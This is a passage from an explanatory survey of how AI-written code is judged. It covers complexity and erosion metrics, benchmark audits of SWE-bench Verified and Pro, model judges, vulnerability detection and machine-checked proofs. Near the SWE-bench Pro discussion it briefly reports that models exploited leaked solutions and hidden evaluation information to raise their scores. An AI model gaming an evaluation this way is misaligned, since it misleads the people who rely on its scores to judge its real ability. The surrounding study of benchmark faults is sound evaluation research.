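| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |

Erosion barely predicted whether the next checkpoint would pass. Of the nine versions of the formula tested, the best had a correlation of −0.136. That version gives length more weight by multiplying complexity by the full line count instead of its square root. Line count alone was a better predictor than any of the nine, but it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in pass rates.

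The highest complexity of any function looks slightly more useful, but program length may explain that too. If it had a correlation of 0.55 with length, which is not high for a complexity measure, its partial correlation with the pass rate, controlling for length, would be zero.

Orlanski and colleagues report a single correlation for each measure and don't break the results down by problem or model. A correlation could exist within some problems but cancel out in the pooled data, as happened with program length on LiveCodeBench.

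### Lowering erosion on purpose

Reducing erosion did not help agents solve more checkpoints in an experiment by Orlanski and colleagues. They gave three models a longer prompt that warned against huge functions, heavy nesting and other bad habits, and erosion fell by between 34% and 58%. The share of strictly solved checkpoints stayed the same for GPT 5.3 Codex, but fell from 10.7% to 9.2% for GPT 5.4 and from 14.8% to 9.2% for GPT 5.5. The prompt also told the agents to avoid unusual defensive checks, which may have made them fail some of the hidden tests on error handling, so the experiment isn't a clean test of whether erosion causes later failures.

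*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment on 35 of the problems with four newer models. Every time an agent changed its code, a tool listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. In the main comparison, the agent also received a list of changed lines that its own tests didn't run. A control group received the same instructions at the same points, without the measurements.

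The feedback nearly eliminated erosion. Average erosion in the control group ranged from 0.05 to 0.70, depending on the model, but with feedback it stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. The share of hidden tests passed at the final checkpoint didn't improve. The pooled estimate was a loss of 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to +0.1, and another analysis found a small but statistically significant loss.

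That interval leaves almost no room for a benefit, but it doesn't show that structure never matters. Chapados and colleagues point out that the programs already passed most of their hidden tests, so there was little left to gain. (A program can pass nearly all its tests and still not count as strictly solved.) They also expect tangled code to do more harm in codebases with millions of lines, which is plausible but untested here. On two other benchmarks, where agents rebuilt Python libraries or updated published projects, the pooled estimates were gains of about three points, though both intervals included zero.

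Much of the improvement in erosion came from splitting functions into smaller ones. When Chapados and colleagues merged functions used only once back into their callers, just 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the four models. Total branching also fell by 14% to 21% for those models, so the agents simplified some code as well as moving it around.

Chapados and colleagues offer another explanation for the missing benefit. Many failures come from misread specifications and missed edge cases in code that is already simple, and simplifying it further doesn't fix them. The even-digits program and the age counter fit this explanation.

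### Newer models

Across the 34 runs on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, the correlation between erosion and the strict score is about −0.19. GPT 6 Astra has the highest strict score, 16.3%, just three checkpoints more than GPT 5.5 solved. The most eroded run, by GPT 6 Sol (0.789), has the second-highest strict score, 15.3%, while the least eroded, by GPT 5.4 (0.280), solved 9.2%.

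The leaderboard also has one run at medium effort and one at very high effort for three of the models. More effort lowered erosion for all three, from 0.700 to 0.495 for Claude Opus 5.5. But at very high effort, Opus 5.5 solved three fewer checkpoints, GPT 6 Sol solved four fewer, and GPT 6 Astra solved three more, and differences that small could easily be luck.

Kadam reports a very different figure, a correlation of −0.97 across current models between erosion on SlopCodeBench and the pass rate on DeepSWE, a separate benchmark of repository-level tasks. Those models ranged from small open ones that solve few tasks to the strongest available, and stronger models tend to write tidier code. The leaderboard mixes prompts, tools and effort settings, which change a model's style without changing its ability much. Erosion can therefore help show which of two models is stronger yet be useless for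 predicting whether a particular program will still work after its next change. CodeBLEU was likewise better at ranking models than at judging individual programs.

### Changing the requirement once

In *MaintainCoder*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a single change. They wrote more than 500 altered versions of 170 problems from five existing benchmarks. Each version adds a feature, changes the inputs or outputs, requires a different data structure, or requires the program to handle errors. Each method under test writes a program for the original problem, and GPT-4o-mini then edits that program to meet the new requirement. Because the same model edits every program, differences in the results should come from the starting code. The main score is pass@5, the chance that at least one of five edited programs passes the new tests.

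MaintainCoder is a chain of model calls that analyse the requirements, choose a design, write the code and repair it. The table compares it with a plain prompt and two other multi-step systems on contest problems. All four used GPT-4o-mini to write the original program.

| Method | Maintainability Index | Cyclomatic complexity | Pass@5 after the change | Lines changed | Lines changed, relative to original |
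|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 56.1 | 6.44 | 23.4% | 18.6 | 81.5% |
| AgentCoder | 60.9 | 8.34 | 18.0% | 22.3 | 42.3% |
| MapCoder | 63.6 | 8.15 | 15.6% | 21.2 | 43.2% |
| MaintainCoder | 60.5 | 2.72 | 27.3% | 19.8 | 21.6% |

MapCoder's programs had the best Maintainability Index but the worst results after the change. They also had higher cyclomatic complexity than the plain prompt's programs, so by that metric they were harder to maintain. The index can rise even when complexity does, because an extra 1.7 points of complexity lowers it by only about 0.2.

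Length doesn't explain MapCoder's high index either. Judging by the last two columns, its original programs averaged very roughly 49 lines, compared with 23 for the plain prompt, and longer code should score lower. Comments are a likely reason, if the tool raised scores for them as Radon does. By the same arithmetic, MaintainCoder's programs averaged about 92 lines, which is mostly why its relative figure for changed lines is low. In absolute terms, GPT-4o-mini changed slightly more lines in MaintainCoder's programs than in the plain prompt's.

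A higher index didn't always go with a lower pass rate. On a second set of contest problems, MapCoder had an index of 66.1 and scored 25.0% after the change, while the plain prompt had an index of 57.8 and scored 24.2%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that static metrics fail to reflect maintenance effort, but in their own tables higher cyclomatic complexity went with worse results on two of three problem sets. They publish averages for 17 methods and models on each set. Across those 17, the correlation between complexity and pass@5 after the change is −0.77 and −0.75 on the two sets of contest problems, and 0.12 on the third set, which mixes easy and hard problems. The correlations for the Maintainability Index are 0.61, 0.34 and −0.27, so a higher index went with better results on the two contest sets and worse results on the third.

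The two strong correlations for complexity are the best evidence so far that a structural metric can predict trouble after a change. However, they are correlations between averages, and many of the 17 methods share the same two underlying models. A program that was wrong before the edit will also probably be wrong after it. On the contest problems in the table, MaintainCoder's original programs had a pass@5 of 57%, compared with 46% for the plain prompt, and both kept about half of that after the change. MaintainCoder's advantage there may come entirely from starting with more correct programs. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the original programs, the starting rates were nearly equal, at 77% and 75%, but MaintainCoder scored 36.7% after the change and the plain prompt 21.9%. Something about the starting code mattered in that case, possibly the simpler functions, the comments or the overall design.

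Wang and colleagues don't report how often AgentCoder's and MapCoder's programs were correct before the change, so it is unclear to what extent the later failures came from the change or from existing errors. Editing only programs that pass their original tests would separate the two.

### GitHub projects that adopted Cursor

Benchmark programs are small and nobody depends on them. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied real projects whose developers had started using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They identified 806 GitHub projects by the settings files that Cursor users add, mostly from August 2024 to March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects without such files. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how the two groups changed over the same months. This method removes any fixed difference between projects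 and any trend that affects all of them.

Commits rose by an estimated 55% in the first month after adoption and 15% in the second, with no significant gain after that. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted. On average, SonarQube's static-analysis warnings were 30% higher than they would otherwise have been, and total cognitive complexity was 42% higher.

Most of the increase in warnings and complexity reflects the amount of code, because both are project totals that grow with the project. When He and colleagues controlled for project size and the pace of development, the effect on warnings disappeared and the effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. The remaining 9% suggests the code was somewhat more complex for its size.

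He and colleagues also found that projects slowed down after becoming more complex, even with size held constant. Their coefficients imply that doubling a project's complexity reduces the number of lines its developers add in the next month by about 39% (the paper's text says 64.5%). This supports the original purpose of these metrics better than anything in the benchmark studies. But the added complexity can't explain why the gain from Cursor faded so quickly. He and colleagues calculate that complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel that gain, far more than the 42% they observed, and they suspect that many developers stopped using the tool.

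He and colleagues ran no tests and counted no bug reports, so the study doesn't show whether the code became less correct. Fewer added lines aren't a sure sign of difficulty either, since developers may add less because a feature is finished. The study was also observational, so adopters may have differed from the other projects in ways that the matching missed, such as starting an ambitious new feature around the time of adoption.

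### What the scores capture

Structural metrics capture the size of generated code more clearly than any other property, and size also best predicts the cost of the next change. On SlopCodeBench, line count accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the next checkpoint's cost. Erosion accounted for about 3%, and line count could explain that entirely if its correlation with erosion were only 0.33.

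Metrics also measure how much a program branches and how the branches are divided among functions. These measurements help a reviewer who has to read the code, unless the agent split functions just to improve the score. Static analysis also covers style and habits such as copying code instead of reusing it.

There is less evidence that code structure predicts maintenance effort beyond what size predicts. That evidence comes mainly from the slowdown in the GitHub projects and the contest problems where simpler functions were associated with better results after a change. A team could reasonably use a rising complexity score to decide when to tidy up an agent's code. It would still have to rerun the old tests after every change, because on SlopCodeBench neither the erosion score nor the line count predicted well which extension would fail.

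## Other ways to judge correctness: tests, model judges and proofs

Most of the experiments so far judged metrics against test results, but tests are also only a proxy for correctness. A test suite tries a few inputs out of many, and the people who write it make mistakes. Work on the main coding benchmarks shows how much these problems matter.

### More tests for HumanEval

The EvalPlus project expanded the HumanEval benchmark to about 80 times as many tests, producing HumanEval+. According to Kadam, the largest falls in models' pass@k were between 19.3% and 28.9%, and the ranking of the models changed. Scores fell because the original tests had missed many of the programs' errors.

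The age counter's mutant, which skips anyone who is exactly 18, shows how a small suite can miss a bug. Suppose each test uses a random list of five ages between 0 and 99. The mutant gives the right answer when the list contains no 18-year-old, which happens 95% of the time. It passes ten such tests with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. With 80 times as many tests, that chance falls below one in 10^17. A tester who tries the boundary needs only one list, `[18]`, so the choice of tests can matter more than their number.

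### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, tests models on real software instead of short functions. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 Python projects, and each uses a bug report or feature request that the project's developers had already resolved. The model receives the description and the old code, and must write its own change. To pass, that change must satisfy tests that failed before the developers' fix, as well as tests that passed both before and after it, which check that nothing else has broken. The model isn't given any of these tests.

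The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, and other fixes might work equally well. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks in 2024, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the review missed many faults.

The new audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description left out. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

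One of the narrow tests comes from Pylint, a static analyser and one of the 12 projects. The task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type annotations. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. If a model solves the problem but names its function something else, the tests stop with an import error before they check anything.

The tests for one task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, are too wide. The task description reports one bug: a function that solves equations of the form x^n ≡ a (mod p) misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. The developers' change fixed this and two other bugs, and the tests check all three. Models often fixed only the bug in the description and so failed the tests.

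The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, which would include any impossible ones. If the other 362 tasks had no such faults, the overall rate would be 16.4%. The research group Epoch AI gave a lower estimate, that roughly 5% to 10% of tasks are invalid.

If no system could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. But Kadam reports that the leading system had reached 97.00% by September 1, 2026. With that score, it failed 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered faulty.

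Memorization probably explains part of this. The 12 projects and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't mention. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce a fix when given only the task's ID. Newer models may also be better at guessing what the developers would have done. Either way, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

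Memorised solutions are a serious problem for comparing models but a much smaller one for judging whether a program works, because a correct fix works even if the model memorised it. Test suites that accept incorrect programs are a worse problem for judging a program, and auditing tasks that models often fail is a poor way to find such suites.

Other researchers looked directly for wrong fixes that pass a benchmark's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that running all of the developers' tests, instead of only the ones SWE-bench selects, lowered the share of solved tasks by 4.5 percentage points on average. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also found that wrong fixes could pass, and built a tool that uses a language model to write more tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and for 97 of 150 tasks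 from the newer SWE-bench Pro.

### Checks written for the purpose

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. Model-based agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of those tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty and has withdrawn its recommendation. Overly strict tests were again among the main faults. But the engineers also gave weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

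Both benchmarks inherited their tests from software projects, whereas DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has tests written specifically for judging models. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 original tasks in 91 open-source projects, and each task has a hand-written program that accepts any implementation with the right observable behaviour. Datacurve says the reference solutions average 668 lines, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro, so simpler tasks don't explain why DeepSWE's checks work better.

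A language model reviewed 735 attempts and recorded where it disagreed with the tests. Vaughan (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Disputed verdict | DeepSWE | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed a wrong solution | 0.3% | 8.5% |
| Tests failed a correct solution | 1.1% | 23.9% |
| Total | 1.4% | 32.4% |

On SWE-bench Pro, wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out in the average pass rate. According to the reviewing model, almost a third of the individual verdicts are wrong, while the pass rate is 15.4 percentage points too low.

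The DeepSWE figures call for some caution because Datacurve audited both its own benchmark and its competitor's, and the reviewing model can also be wrong. OpenAI's engineers counted broken tasks, not disputed attempts, so their 30% doesn't directly confirm the 32.4%. But they reached their figure without Datacurve's reviewer, which makes a large error rate on SWE-bench Pro believable.

Models can also exploit faults in a test set-up. Kadam cites an audit of SWE-bench Pro which found that models had used leaked solutions and hidden evaluation information, and that they scored substantially worse once these were removed. Tests, like metrics, become less reliable when a model can optimise for the score.

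### A failing test is a counterexample

So tests are a proxy, and sometimes a bad one. They are still a different kind of proxy from a code metric.

A sound test suite checks a program against its specification, though only on some of the allowed inputs. A failed test identifies an input for which the program is wrong, which a Maintainability Index of 74.3 cannot do. Anyone can run the program on `[18]`, see that it returns 0, and confirm that the answer should be 1. This shows that the program is incorrect without further statistics, regardless of which model wrote it or how long it is.

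Failing a test shows that a program is wrong only if the test is valid. The `get_annotation` test isn't valid, because it requires a name that the task doesn't. A reviewer can discover this by comparing the test's code with the task, and can then delete the requirement. OpenAI's engineers found so many faults because they could make this comparison. Reviewers can't audit a complexity score in the same way, because it doesn't specify what the program should do.

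Adding a sound test to a suite can also catch more wrong programs without ever rejecting a correct one. Adding more metrics, however, can make predictions worse. In the York experiment, a regression with all 53 complexity measures usually predicted test results less well than one with only a few of them.

Passing randomly chosen tests can support an upper bound on a program's failure rate, even when not every input has been checked. Suppose a program is wrong on at least 1% of the inputs in some population. The probability that it passes 300 tests drawn at random from that population is at most 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 passes are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. They are no evidence about unusual inputs that the random draw rarely produces, where attackers and customers tend to find bugs.

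The objection still holds on one point, the amount of work. Somebody has to know the right answers, and writing checks by hand for 113 tasks takes much more work than running Radon. Asking a language model to judge the programs looks easier.

### Language models as judges

A model judge is a language model that reads a task and a program and returns a score. It needs no tests or reference solution. Unlike a structural metric, it receives the specification, so it could in principle distinguish the age counter from its mutant.

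Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, measured how well judges do this (they are a different team from the one behind MaintainCoder). Their benchmark has 1,962 programs in Python, Java and C++, each with a score for the effort needed to make it ready for use:

- 5: nothing to fix
- 4: works, but needs small improvements in quality
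- 3: works, but needs restructuring
- 2: wrong, with a small repair needed
- 1: wrong, with major restructuring needed
- 0: not worth repairing

The researchers started with correct solutions and had language models apply one or more of 45 editing rules. Some rules damage only the code's quality, for example by replacing descriptive names with single letters or merging helper functions into one long function. Others introduce bugs, such as an off-by-one boundary. The researchers ran the tests to check whether each edited program still worked. To create examples with a score of 0, they paired programs with unrelated tasks. An experienced programmer then spent about 25 seconds per program checking the scores and left 73% of them unchanged.

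The study compared three kinds of judge with metrics based on similarity to a reference. ICE-Score uses a single prompt to get a score from a model, CodeJudge has the model list faults before scoring, and CodeVisionary lets it use tools and run the code before several copies discuss the result. The table gives rank correlations between the scores from some of these methods and the true scores.

| Method | All programs | Without unrelated programs |
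|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Edit similarity | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| ICE-Score, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| CodeJudge, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| CodeVisionary, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| ICE-Score, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| CodeVisionary, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.40 |

CodeBLEU's correlation with correctness came mostly from separating out programs written for a different task, and so did CrystalBLEU's high distinguishability. The model judges also became less accurate when these unrelated programs were removed, but they could still rank the remaining programs moderately well.

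Wang and colleagues also tested separately how well each method separated working programs from broken ones. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no labels, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. ICE-Score reached between 0.35 and 0.40, higher than the similarity metrics. If half of the programs worked and both kinds of mistake were equally common, those scores would correspond to about 68% to 70% correct verdicts.

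That is better than guessing but not nearly good enough to replace tests. The broken programs here include those paired with unrelated tasks, which nearly all the judges identified easily, so accuracy on subtle bugs is probably lower. CodeVisionary improved the coefficient by 17% with DeepSeek and 21% with Gemini. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to its tools, which let it run a program instead of predicting the result.

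**Rating quality.** The order reversed when the task was to pick out high-quality programs among the working ones, with the similarity metrics reaching 0.25 to 0.33 and the judges only 0.05 to 0.15. Wang and colleagues conclude that "rule-based metrics remain the most robust method" for assessing quality.

This supports metrics less than it seems to, because "rule-based" here means similarity to a reference solution. The study tested no structural metric such as the Maintainability Index. The benchmark also favours similarity. Its low-quality programs are damaged copies of good ones, and its pool of top-rated programs started with the reference solutions. A metric that measures distance from the reference can therefore detect the damage without measuring quality.

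The finding that model judges are weak is more convincing, because other work has found it too. On a benchmark Kadam cites, language models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java programs and 0.02 for Python. An older model built from static code features reached 0.31 for Java.

Most of the judges also scored programs too low. With the unrelated programs left out, the true scores averaged 2.94. The highest average from any judge was 2.36, and the others were 39% to 53% below the true average. A developer who accepted only programs with a score above 3 would reject a lot of working code. The tool-using judge's scores also varied more from run to run than those from a single prompt, whereas Radon gives the same number every time.

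A program's appearance also affects model judges' scores. In another study Kadam cites, every judge changed its scores after superficial edits, such as renaming variables or adding comments, even when the judge wrote tests first.

DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are old models by now, and a current judge would probably be better at checking whether a program works. A better judge can also predict that the program will fail on a specific input, which a metric can't do. If the program does fail when run on that input, the failure is a counterexample, regardless of how reliable the judge is in general.

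### Code metrics and vulnerable functions

*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) found that code metrics did as well as the best language models at detecting security vulnerabilities. The comparison used PrimeVul, a collection of 224,533 C and C++ functions from 755 open-source projects. Only 6,062 of the functions (2.7%) are vulnerable.

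The researchers computed 23 metrics for every function, including cyclomatic complexity, the numbers of loops, local variables and `goto` statements, and the frequency of memory operations. They then used an automatic procedure, with a ten-minute limit, to train a classifier on these metrics. They compared the classifier with five language models for code, which they trained further on the same data. They also compared it with two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they only prompted and tested on a sample of 2,000 functions.

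Accuracy would be useless as a score here, because calling every function safe is right about 97% of the time. Weissberg and colleagues used F1, which combines precision (the share of warnings that are right) with recall (the share of vulnerable functions found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | Parameters | F1, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 20.7 |
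| 23 code metrics | 7 million | 20.3 |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 19.5 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 7 billion | 18.6 |
| LineVul | 125 million | 18.5 |
| StarCoder 2 | 7 billion | 17.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not public | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | not public | 5.3 |
| Random guessing | none | 4.4 |

The gap between UniXcoder and the metrics is well within the uncertainty, but the metrics matched the best models in this study because those models were poor. An F1 of 20 could mean, for instance, that four out of five warnings are false and four out of five vulnerabilities are missed. GPT-4o did about as well as a program that flags every function, which would score around 5.

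Function size probably explains much of the metrics' success. The number of local variables alone achieved more than 90% of the F1 score of all 23 metrics combined, and the number of nodes in the syntax tree was also among the best single predictors. Both tend to grow with function length, which Weissberg and colleagues did not control for.

They then tested whether the language models were using the same information. A simple regression could recover most of the metrics from the models' internal representations, and giving the models the metrics as extra input changed their F1 by less than 0.14 points on average. The models' predictions also correlated with the metrics. Finally, the researchers took the versions of each function just before and after its neighbouring code changes, and compared the change in each model's prediction with the changes in the metrics. The metrics accounted for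 42% of the variation in UniXcoder's predictions, 38% in PDBERT's and 25% in LineVul's, but almost none of the variation in the two larger models' predictions.

Weissberg and colleagues call this a causal effect, which slightly overstates the finding, because a real code change alters many things at once. If a developer adds a missing check on the length of an input, the function gains a branch and becomes safer, and a model could respond to the check itself rather than to the extra branch. A more cautious claim is that the three smaller models' verdicts tracked the metrics closely.

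These results don't show how well 2026 models find vulnerabilities, because the five specialised models were small and GPT-4o is several generations old. The set-up also limits any model by showing it one function in isolation. A function that copies text into a fixed space in memory may be safe only if all of its callers check the length first. Today's agents can open the callers' code and run attacks against it. In the verification project by Anthropic and the company Theorem described below, Claude found and patched bugs in real libraries. But Category, a company that has verified critical parts of the Monad blockchain, reports that its verification work uncovered bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

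The result would hold today only if a current agent with access to the whole project did no better than the 23 metrics. That seems unlikely, but only rerunning the experiment could settle it. Either way, Weissberg and colleagues are right in their main recommendation that anyone who claims a model understands vulnerable code should first check that it outperforms a few simple counts.

### Machine-checked proofs

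A proof can show that a program is correct for every input, including those not covered by tests. For the age counter, the claim to prove is that after the loop has read the first k ages, `n` equals the number of those ages that are 18 or over. This is true at the start, when k and `n` are both 0. If it is true after k ages, it stays true after the next one, because an age of 18 or over raises both `n` and the actual count by one, and a lower age leaves both unchanged. So the claim holds at the end of the list, and the function returns the right answer for every list.

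The same argument fails for the mutant because, when the next age is exactly 18, the true count rises but `n` doesn't. This failure comes from the one character where the two programs differ, so a proof can distinguish them even though their structural scores are identical.

For larger programs, people make mistakes in such arguments, so they write them in a formal language and have a computer check every step. Lean is a widely used system for this. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of checking, because the checker only has to decide whether a given proof is valid. Without a valid proof, the check doesn't establish whether the program is correct or incorrect.

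Proving programs correct has traditionally taken a lot of labor. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would change this, because their mistakes do little harm when they write proofs. If a model writes an invalid proof, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. The checker is a small program that is itself verified, so it is very unlikely to accept an invalid proof.

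*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports on work with Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found, since no valid proof exists for a property that the code doesn't have.

One of those libraries is for RISC-V computer chips. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Within those limits, this is far stronger than any guarantee from testing, because it covers every input, including ones an attacker might design. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and it doesn't show that the library computes the right results.

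The age counter illustrates that last gap. None of its three versions, including the one that always returns 0, can cause a memory error. The same security proof would therefore hold for all three, although only one counts adults correctly.

Other projects aim at full correctness. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) verified cryptographic code from real products. Existing tools translate the code from Rust into Lean. Separate libraries define the mathematical operations the code should carry out, and AI systems built for theorem proving then prove that the translated code matches those definitions. Cryptography suits this approach well because mathematicians have usually defined what the code should compute before anyone programs it.

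### Errors in the specification

A proof shows that a program agrees with its formal specification, but someone still has to write the specification, and it can be wrong. If a programmer specifies that the function should count people "over 18" when the legal rule is "18 or over", the checker will correctly accept a proof that the mutant meets the specification, and the original can't be proved correct.

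A language model can make this mistake as easily as a person. If GPT-4o had also written a formal specification for its even-digits program, it might well have specified even numbers and then proved that the wrong program met that specification. A proof helps with a misread task only if the person or model that wrote the specification read the task correctly.

A specification can also be true but incomplete. For example, one natural theorem about a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Two functions that return their input unchanged satisfy this theorem without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens when the decompressor receives a damaged file, which is what an attacker would send. Each gap needs its own theorem, and the proof system won't detect that one is missing.

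Finally, every proof depends on parts that nobody has proved, such as the definitions in the specification and, for Klaus and colleagues, the translation from Rust to Lean. If the translation changes the meaning of the code, the proof is about a different program. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct, a cryptography company, used Claude Opus to verify the mathematics behind its VEIL system. The work took one to two times as long as writing the VEIL paper and revealed a real bug. However, a mistake in the unproved definitions made one theorem weaker than the claim in the paper. The weaker theorem would have been easier to prove, and Lean would have accepted the proof. Claude proved the stronger one as well, but Lean could not determine which of the two the company wanted. Succinct found most of the problems only after building a tool to help people read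 and review the theorems, and it recommends building one as early as possible.
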